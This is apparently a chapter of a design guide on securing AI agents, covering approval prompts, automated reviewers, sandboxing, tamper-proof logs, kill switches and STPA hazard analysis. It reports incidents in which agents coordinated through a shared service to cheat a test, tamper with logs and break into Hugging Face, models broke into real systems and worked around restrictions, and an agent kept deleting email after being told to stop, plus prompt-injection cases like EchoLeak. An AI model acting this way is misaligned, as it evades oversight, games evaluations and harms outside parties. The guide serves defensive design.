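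The options for refusing a request also need to be designed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The travel assistant could offer "not this flight" and "don't book any flight" as separate answers.

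Human approval doesn't work if the rule requiring it exists only in the model's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The harness should hold the tool call until it receives the user's click directly, because a malicious email could imitate approval that arrived as text in the model's context.

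### How much a clearer request helps

Even a complete approval request may not reveal the problem if the important fact comes from an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless.

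Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
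| Inputs, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version stated, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked this to the logged events. A trusted recorder, not the agent, supplied the facts. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether reorganising that information helped further, since the statistical interval includes the possibility of no effect.

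People using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They made only a dozen decisions each, and half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, would probably do worse.

### Evidence that people stop reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse some requests.

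Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue, automation bias (the over-trust that IMDA warns about) or both could explain this decline, and the experiment can't separate them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts.

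Independent surveys also find inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings about the risks to make people read approval prompts.

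In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so actual attention may be lower.

Some users change how they supervise agents instead of stopping altogether. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Approving automatically and interrupting when needed may be reasonable for code that users can restore, but interrupting an agent doesn't recover an email it has already sent.

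### Fewer prompts and time to undo

The six agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite and want a person to approve every high-impact action. Anthropic argues that constant prompts lead users to click through them by reflex. By 12 November 2026, the company had made automated review the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

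The two positions overlap. The agencies don't ask for approval of every action, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The remaining disagreement is about how to handle everything in between.

One way to reduce approval requests is to ask only before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent following this rule would stop about once every 125 actions. However, a model classified each call individually, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the invoice example.

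Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions either. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| How the group controlled the agent | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18 | 60% |
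| Decided only what a model passed on to them | 10 | 54% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people in the second group, so they had the chance to stop every one. The third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The session was too short to test long-term fatigue, but it shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, which is another reason to remove access that the agent doesn't need.

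An undo window can also reduce approval prompts. The harness could delay an outgoing email by ten minutes, or hold a seat until the evening so that the user can review several bookings at once. Someone still has to review these actions before the window closes. The assistant shouldn't buy a non-refundable hotel room while the user may still cancel the flight for that trip. An undo window also can't protect private data that has already left the system.

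### A second model as reviewer

Automated review gives routine decisions to another model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps text planted in tool results from reaching the reviewer. A fast first check allows most actions, and a slower second check reasons about the rest. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

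The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment. It missed 116, and the human testers had refused only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Routine human approval after automated review adds very little if the person isn't paying attention.

The reviewer did somewhat worse on a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

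In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher miss rates in an independent test. They ran 128 development and operations tasks with each of three coding agents and recorded which out-of-scope actions the automated reviewers approved.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 |
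| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 |

These actions were much less obvious than the planted commands. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help.

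Writing the missing rule into the request cut the reviewers' miss rates on those 132 actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A request form with a field for whose files the agent may delete could therefore prevent more mistakes than a better reviewer.

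The unstated rules are also the best argument for keeping people involved. The user knows whose files the request was about and could spot the mistake if the approval prompt showed the owner's name. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. It makes sense to use automated review for routine actions and save human approval for decisions that depend on what the user meant.

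In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation. He doesn't see how any reviewer could catch a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal step in running tests, so he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Users may also have little say over the reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that automated review is often the only alternative to repeated prompts that commercial agents offer.

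A team that keeps human checkpoints should measure whether they work. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate could mean that people aren't reading the requests or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To find out which, the team can occasionally insert a request that people should refuse and set the harness to discard it whatever they answer. If most people approve it, the team should tighten the agent's limits or remove the action, because the checkpoint isn't providing much protection.

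## Containing, recording and stopping an agent

Some harmful tool calls will get past both the automated checks and a distracted user. A team therefore needs controls that still work when those fail: limits on what the agent can reach, a record it can't alter and a way to stop it. These controls are hard to add later because they depend on where the agent's code runs and which system writes the log.

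### Isolation and a single way out

An isolated run environment is a container or virtual machine that holds only what the current task needs. If the travel assistant writes a script to compare fares, the script runs there with the search results and a scratch folder. The harness, tokens, policy rules and logs stay outside, where the script can't change them.

The environment also needs a controlled connection to the outside world, usually through a gateway. This separate program records every outbound request, checks its destination against a short allow list and forwards it only if the destination is listed. The travel assistant's list might contain the booking service and two airlines. If a planted instruction makes a script send passport details to an unknown address, the gateway blocks the connection. The gateway can also add the access token to each permitted request, so code in the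 environment never holds a token.

An allow list is only as safe as the services on it. If it includes a file-sharing site, the agent can leak data to anyone who can open a file there. A permitted service might also forward requests to destinations that aren't on the list.

Single-use infrastructure limits how long a failure lasts. The harness creates a new environment for each task and destroys it afterwards, so a malicious file left in that environment is deleted along with it. The assistant's saved notes remain, as does anything stored in a service that several runs share.

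### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 already used parts of this design. The company's technical report describes a separate container for each run and an internal service that supplied software packages so that agents didn't have to contact the internet directly. Many runs used the same credential for that service. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Later that month, agents found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

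The agents behind the July break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July after an outage, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July, agents had found another flaw and another way to leave messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using weaknesses in its systems and credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

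*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for the evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026). They tried to make the scoring software accept the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

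Separate containers didn't isolate the agents, because the agents left messages in a service that all the runs shared. A designer should treat any shared service as part of the sandbox. Each run needs its own credential, with permission to fetch packages but not to store anything, and the service needs its own outbound allow list.

OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI detected the activity that led to its full investigation.

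Monitoring is of little use unless the team decides in advance which alerts stop the agent. A rule to end the run whenever the agent contacts an unlisted destination leaves an on-call engineer much less to interpret than an instruction to investigate unusual activity.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies difficult tasks without a safe exit as another cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. To avoid this problem, the travel assistant should be able to report that no flight meets the user's conditions, and the harness should end a search after a set number of calls.

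The main model was an unreleased prototype with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use. A travel assistant is much less likely to break out of its container. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so a team that replaces its assistant's model may also need a more secure environment to contain it.

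### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet from the start. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

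A team can check for this fault automatically by having the harness try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and refuse to start the agent if the connection succeeds. Telling a model that its environment is simulated is also risky, because if that is false, the model has lost a reason to be careful.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) covered one of these cases, from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia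 police site on unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months.

A browsing tool that could load pages but not submit forms would probably have prevented the false tip. If the travel assistant tries another way to do something the harness has just blocked, the harness should pause the run until a person has reviewed it.

### The ten US practices

In October, the US government responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Its ten practices follow the five stages of managing an incident. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on such test environments.

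| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the harm and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents run again |
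| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the three agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. The company behind the travel assistant could ignore the advice about agents copying model weights but use most of the other technical controls, including the monitored gateway, a strict allow list, single-use infrastructure and a fast way to terminate an agent. The agencies also want organisations to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, which OpenAI's package service failed to do.

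Designers should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An internal administration page without a password is therefore unsafe even if no person would ever find it. The same assumption is a reason not to rely on any single barrier.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation, so the forbidden internet access in May would probably have counted. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't become one.

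An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies therefore don't count actions that result from prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. A planted email that makes the travel assistant pay a stranger is an attack, whereas the company has had a control incident if the assistant bypasses the approval step because that is the quickest way to finish a booking.

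The distinction helps a team find the right fix, but the team may not know the cause when the alert arrives. The same stop procedure should cover both, and the team can classify the event afterwards. The announcement by NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That description could include injection and leave out a breach with no outside effects, so a team should take its definition from the practices themselves.

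### What the log needs to hold

Suppose the travel assistant has paid 480 euros to the wrong hotel. An investigator would need the following records.

| Record | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The employee, the assistant and the grant | Who the assistant was acting for |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tool descriptions and policy rules | Which configuration made the choice |
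| Context | The request, the organiser's email and the search results, each with its source | What could have influenced the model |
| Tool call | Payee, account number and amount, exactly as sent | What the assistant tried to do |
| Decision | The rule that allowed the call, the approval screen and the user's answer | Why it went ahead |
| Result | The hotel's booking number and the payment reference | What changed outside the system |
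| Links | The previous step and any parent agent | Where the action fits in a longer chain |

A log without the context would show that the assistant paid the wrong hotel, but not whether an email, a guest review or the model's own error caused the mistake. Rerunning the agent may not reveal the cause, because it can act differently on the same prompt. The log can include the model's stated reasoning, but only as a claim to compare with its actions. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend looking for discrepancies between the two. They also recommend keeping a unified log of all messages between agents and presenting tool results in a form that people can read.

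*CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice centred on whether an organisation can use its logs when it is attacked. A team can test this beforehand by choosing one booking a month and asking someone who didn't build the agent to reconstruct it from the logs.

The agent must not be able to edit this record. The six agencies recommend running agents in enclaves without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The harness and the gateway can each send entries to a separate service that accepts additions but no changes. If the gateway recorded a connection with no matching tool call in the harness's entries, something has bypassed the harness. The entries can still contain planted text copied from emails and web pages, so any model that summarises the log is reading untrusted content.

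### Volume and privacy

Complete logs grow quickly because an agent rereads most of its context at every step. Suppose a task takes 20 model calls, the first call reads 5,000 tokens, and each later call reads 2,000 more than the one before. Saving the full context at every call would store 480,000 tokens, even though the last call's 43,000 tokens include everything from the earlier calls. If the harness saves each piece of text once and lists the pieces that each call used, the log is about one-eleventh the size and loses nothing. When the harness compresses the context, it also has to save the compressed version, because that is what the model read.

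People still can't read all of this as it happens. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is so much data. A travel assistant makes far fewer calls, and rules in ordinary code can catch many important events, such as a payment without a matching approval.

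Privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete record. The travel assistant's log would contain passport numbers, travel plans and private emails, including messages from people who have never heard of the assistant. An attacker who couldn't get into the mailbox might try the log instead. The harness can leave out passwords and tokens, since an investigator needs only an identifier for the token, but removing all personal text would remove evidence of an injection.

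A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of actions for a long time and the text that the model read for a shorter one, in encrypted storage that only investigators can open. The shorter period still has to cover the time before anyone notices an incident. The first note on OpenAI's message board dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert on 19 July. A company that deleted such text after 30 days would have lost the earliest text by the time of the alert. Ninety days might suit the travel assistant, if deletion stops as soon as someone suspects an incident.

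### Stopping the agent

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent's work, because the harness can keep running, services will still accept the agent's tokens, and other agents may be working on parts of the task. A stop mechanism has to deal with all of these.

| Step | In the travel assistant | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the loop | The harness stops calling the model and rejects new tool calls | The model finds another way to continue |
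| Revoke tokens | The authorisation server withdraws the grant, and the gateway blocks the assistant at once | A copied token works until it expires |
| Cancel queued actions | The harness deletes delayed emails, retries and the fare watch | An email goes out ten minutes after the stop |
| End sub-agents | The harness ends every agent that the assistant started, and any that those started | A hotel-booking agent completes its part of the trip |
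| Preserve evidence | The harness freezes the environment and copies its memory and files | Automatic clean-up destroys what an investigator needs |

The harness should take these steps without the model's cooperation. The researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop could only send messages to the model. The steps should also run almost simultaneously, but the harness has to suspend automatic clean-up before it ends anything. This is easy to forget with single-use environments, because they delete themselves by design.

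Revocation has to cover credentials that the agent obtained or created as well as those the team gave it. At OpenAI, agents had created a lasting user account in the package service, which would have survived a simple token reset. To end sub-agents, the harness must have recorded which agent started which. Making each sub-agent's token depend on the parent's grant is simpler, because withdrawing the grant then cuts off the whole group.

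Some actions will be unfinished when the agent is stopped. If the harness has sent a payment but received no reply, the money may or may not have moved, and retrying could charge the employee twice. The harness should give each payment a unique reference before sending it, then use that reference to check the payment's status with the payment service. The team also has to decide how to leave unfinished actions in a safe state, such as by releasing a held seat or letting it expire.

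Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends listing an AI system's service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident. He also suggests a decision tree that covers what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the travel assistant, an engineer might suspend payments but leave flight search running, which is much easier to approve at night than shutting down the whole product. The team should rehearse the stop with a real booking in progress, because an untested stop may not reach every queue.

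### Rolling back and restarting

Rollback returns the agent to a version that worked, including its model, instructions, tools, policy rules and saved notes. If the team restores everything except the notes, a planted preference for a fraudulent travel agency will remain in them. The team therefore needs dated copies of the notes, and it should check whether its model supplier will keep the older model available.

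Restoring the agent doesn't reverse what it did elsewhere, so the log has to show which bookings to cancel, which payments to dispute and whom to notify.

Restarting an agent should require more justification than stopping it. An unnecessary stop loses the travel company a few hours of bookings, whereas OpenAI's agents were back on the internet the day after its tests resumed on 7 July. Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the agent. According to Johnson, the US practices call for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after they have been informed of the risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a travel assistant, a page may be enough if it describes the cause of the failure, the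 fix and a test in which the failure no longer occurs.

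## From framework to architecture: a worked example

The six design decisions have to fit together in one system, and a team may need to show a manager or customer what each choice is based on. The table lists where each framework deals with each decision. It cites the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners by heading, because the recommendations aren't numbered. It cites IMDA by section number and OWASP by risk number.

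| Decision | Joint guidance | Singapore framework | OWASP Top 10 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Oversight mechanisms; Progressive deployment | 2.1.1, 2.1.2 | No number, but "least agency" is the list's guiding principle | Article 14 |
| Identity | Identity management; Privileges and authentication | 2.1.2 | ASI03, ASI07 | Silent |
| Untrusted content | Controlled context; Input management | 2.1.1, 2.3.1 | ASI01, ASI06 | Article 15 |
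| Tools | Manage third-party components | 2.1.2, 2.3.1 | ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 | Supplier agreements only |
| Approval | Human in the loop | 2.2.2 | ASI09 | Article 14 |
| Containment | Isolation; Resilience; Monitoring and auditing | 2.1.2, 2.3.3 | ASI08, ASI10 | Articles 12 and 14 |

The table has no columns for NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 because they cover how an organisation makes and records such decisions but don't prescribe the outcome. The AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems, and the travel assistant probably isn't one.

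An entry in the table is rarely specific enough to build from. IMDA's section 2.2.2 suggests letting users require approval for purchases "above a certain amount", but the right amount depends on the company. OWASP's numbers identify threats, so citing ASI01 shows only that a team thought about goal hijacking. The team still needs a way to turn each entry into a rule that software can enforce.

### Four steps from losses to rules

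The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, along with its security version, STPA-Sec, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. They reason that security risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components, which checking each component separately would miss. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes that STPA can reveal.

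Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses, which can be anything that the people involved find unacceptable to lose, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what feedback each controller receives.
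3. Go through each controller's actions and find the circumstances in which they would lead to a hazard. Write each finding as a constraint.
4. Work out why those unsafe actions might happen, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

The handbook uses a nuclear plant to explain why hazards and losses are separate. Engineers can't control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control whether the plant releases it. Similarly, the company behind the travel assistant can't stop strangers from sending malicious emails, but it can control whether text in an email can trigger a payment.

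Leveson and Thomas say STPA is most efficient when it starts before the main design decisions, because its results can then shape the architecture. A team needs only one controller, one action and one controlled process to begin.

Engineers already use STPA in aviation, but its use on AI is recent. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) proposed it for the most advanced models, noting that their developers didn't describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to look for causes of people losing control of AI systems.

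*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent much like the travel assistant. The agent resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. In the example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as intended.

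The analysis starts with what each person values. A leak is a loss for the user, who values privacy, and a late update is a loss for the other attendees, who value timely notice. Doshi and colleagues turn each loss into a requirement in ordinary language, then into a rule that software can check, such as sending every attendee one email directly after each change. They sort the rules into four types: flows to block, flows to require, flows to allow without asking, and flows that the user must confirm.

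### Losses, hazards and who controls what

Suppose the travel assistant has six tools. It can read mail, search the web, read the calendar, edit the calendar, send mail, and book and pay. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| L1: The company pays for travel nobody wanted | H1: The assistant commits money to a trip the user didn't request |
| L2: Private information reaches the wrong person | H2: Text from the mailbox or calendar goes to someone who had no access to it |
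| L3: The user or a colleague misses a trip or meeting | H3: The bookings, the calendar and what people have been told don't match |

"The model is hijacked" is not on the list because it is a cause, and the handbook warns against confusing causes with hazards. A planted email and a mistake about the date can both lead to H1, so a team that listed only hijacking could overlook the mistake. "The assistant can spend money" isn't a hazard either, because the assistant needs that ability to do its job.

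The control structure has four controllers, listed here from the most authority to the least.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Set limits, choose the tools, stop the assistant | Logs and card statements |
| User | Request a trip; approve, refuse or cancel | Proposals, approval screens and confirmations |
| Harness | Run, hold or refuse a tool call | Results from each service; running totals |
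| Model | Request a tool call | Tool results, including emails and web pages |

A stranger who emails the user has no row because they have no authority, but their text is still part of the model's feedback. The handbook describes a controller that treats a climbing aircraft as descending. A planted email can mislead the model about the conference dates in much the same way. Unlike a faulty altitude reading, the email can also contain an instruction.

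Leveson and Thomas also distinguish control from obedience, since a controller's orders might not be followed. A model likewise might not follow an instruction in its prompt, so the constraints belong in the harness.

### Finding the unsafe actions

The handbook lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to booking and paying.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
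| It doesn't happen | The user approves a ticket, but the assistant doesn't buy it before the hold expires (H3) |
| It happens | The assistant buys a ticket nobody requested (H1) |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before the user has confirmed the dates (H1) |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A fare watch continues after the user cancels the trip (H1) |

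The last row applies only to continuous actions, such as a fare watch. Security reviewers can easily miss the first row because a blocked payment looks safe. If the harness refuses a payment or an approval request expires, the harness must notify the user, who may otherwise arrive at the airport without a ticket.

After doing the same for the other tools, the team could arrive at these constraints. The last column uses Doshi and colleagues' four types of rule.

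| Constraint | Hazard | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every booking matches a trip that the user entered | H1 | Block all others |
| Unapproved spending stays below a set daily amount | H1 | Confirm anything above it |
| A message contains nothing from the mailbox or calendar that its recipient couldn't already see | H2 | Block all others |
| Every booking appears in the calendar, and everyone affected by a moved meeting receives notice | H3 | Require |

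Reading and searching go on the allow list. The constraints don't specify how to meet them because, as the handbook warns, naming a solution this early can hide better ones. For example, the third constraint could be met with a filter, a fixed message template or an assistant that can't send mail at all.

In the fourth step, the team looks for ways each constraint could fail. The assistant might book an unwanted trip because it acted on a planted email, used last year's invitation, or repeated a payment after losing the airline's reply. A safe order can also have no effect, such as when the user cancels a hotel booking but the hotel never receives the cancellation. The harness therefore needs to wait for the hotel's confirmation.

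### Why one model shouldn't hold all six tools

The next table checks each tool against the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

| Tool | Untrusted text | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes something or sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the web | Yes | No | Yes, because a search can contain private text |
| Read the calendar | Yes, in other people's invitations | Yes | No |
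| Edit the calendar | No | No | Yes |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Book and pay | No, if it returns only fixed fields | Yes, the card | Yes |

A single model with all six tools has all three properties, and it would still have them if any one tool were removed. Nine of the 15 possible pairs of tools combine all three properties. One of these pairs is reading mail and searching the web, although neither tool seems designed to send anything.

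*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of a real attack called EchoLeak that used such a combination. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to an organisation that uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the conversation, it follows the instructions and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and Copilot acts with the employee's permissions.

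### A reader and an actuator

This design uses the six agencies' roles of orchestrator, reader and actuator. The orchestrator is ordinary code, because booking a trip usually follows the same steps. The reader is a language model that can read mail, the calendar and the web but has no write access.

The actuator holds the other three tools and doesn't need a language model. It accepts only typed fields, each of which holds a fixed kind of value, such as a date or a number from a list. IMDA recommends strict input formats for tools and says agents should communicate through typed function calls instead of free text.

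Even without write access, a reader with both mail and web search can still put private text into a search. The reader therefore works in two runs with separate contexts. The first run has access to the mailbox and calendar but not the web, and it returns a city from a list of 300 and two dates within the next year. The second run has no access to the mailbox or calendar. It searches the web using those three values and the conference name that the user entered, and it returns the number of one offer from the booking service.

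An attacker who hijacks the first run can still hide information in the choice of city and dates. With 300 cities and 365 options for each of the two dates, there are about 40 million combinations, or roughly 25 bits. That is enough to pass a four-digit code to a website that receives the search, but not a sentence from an email. If the user enters the city and the month, only about 30 × 30 = 900 combinations remain, too few to carry a four-digit code in one search. An attacker could still spread the code over several searches, so the harness should also limit the number of searches.

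The actuator accepts the following fields:

| Tool | Fields it accepts | What the actuator does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Book and pay | Offer number | Looks up the price, route and seller; books only for this user |
| Edit the calendar | Event number and new time, or a booking number | Saves the old version; adds no guests |
| Send mail | Event number and template number | Takes the recipients and times from the event |

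The actuator can send a message such as "Our meeting on Tuesday has moved to 3 p.m." The message format has no field for the reason, so the message can't reveal a medical appointment. This protects the user from mistakes by the model as well as from attackers.

Fixed templates make the assistant less useful. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent for their scheduling task partly because it can negotiate by email. If the user's colleague replies that 4 p.m. would be better, the travel assistant can read the reply and propose the new time, but it can't explain why the user needs to keep the original one, so the user has to write that email.

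Doshi and colleagues tested similar rules in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. It found no such sequence once the rules were added, and the agent could still create and move an event and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it comes from a formal model rather than a running agent.

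The result also depends on correct labels for private data. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP tool declare its capabilities, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. A team with six tools can write these labels itself without waiting for suppliers to adopt the proposal.

### Setting the limits

Suppose the company card has a limit of $10,000. The harness requires approval for any booking over $200 and allows at most two smaller bookings a day without approval. The assistant can therefore spend at most 2 × $200 = $400 a day without approval, or 4% of the card limit.

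The rule needs both parts. Without the limit on the number of bookings, a hijacked reader could trigger fifty bookings at $200 each and use up the entire $10,000. Without the $200 threshold, it could do the same with two expensive bookings.

If two copies of the assistant keep separate totals, the daily cap effectively doubles to $800, so the harness has to keep one total for both. It should compare the final price, including taxes and fees, with the threshold. It should also count each booking before sending the payment, because otherwise several bookings could start at the same moment and all pass the check.

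A daily cap limits the total loss only if someone notices the problem. At $400 a day, an attacker would reach the card limit after 25 days. The assistant should therefore notify the user of every purchase, and the company could add a monthly cap of $1,000 on unapproved bookings. Neither cap applies to purchases the user approves, so the user could still approve a $2,000 ticket to the wrong city.

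On a typical day, the assistant makes 40 tool calls that the user could be asked to approve: 30 reads, 6 calendar edits, 3 messages and 1 booking. Each approval might take roughly 33 seconds, the median time per decision for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the clearest approval screen.

| Calls that need approval | Prompts a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 40 | 22 minutes |
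| Edits, messages and bookings | 10 | 5.5 minutes |
| Messages and bookings | At most 4 | About 2 minutes |

The team chooses the last option. The user sees only three prompts if the booking costs $200 or less. The reads change nothing, and the user can undo the calendar edits.

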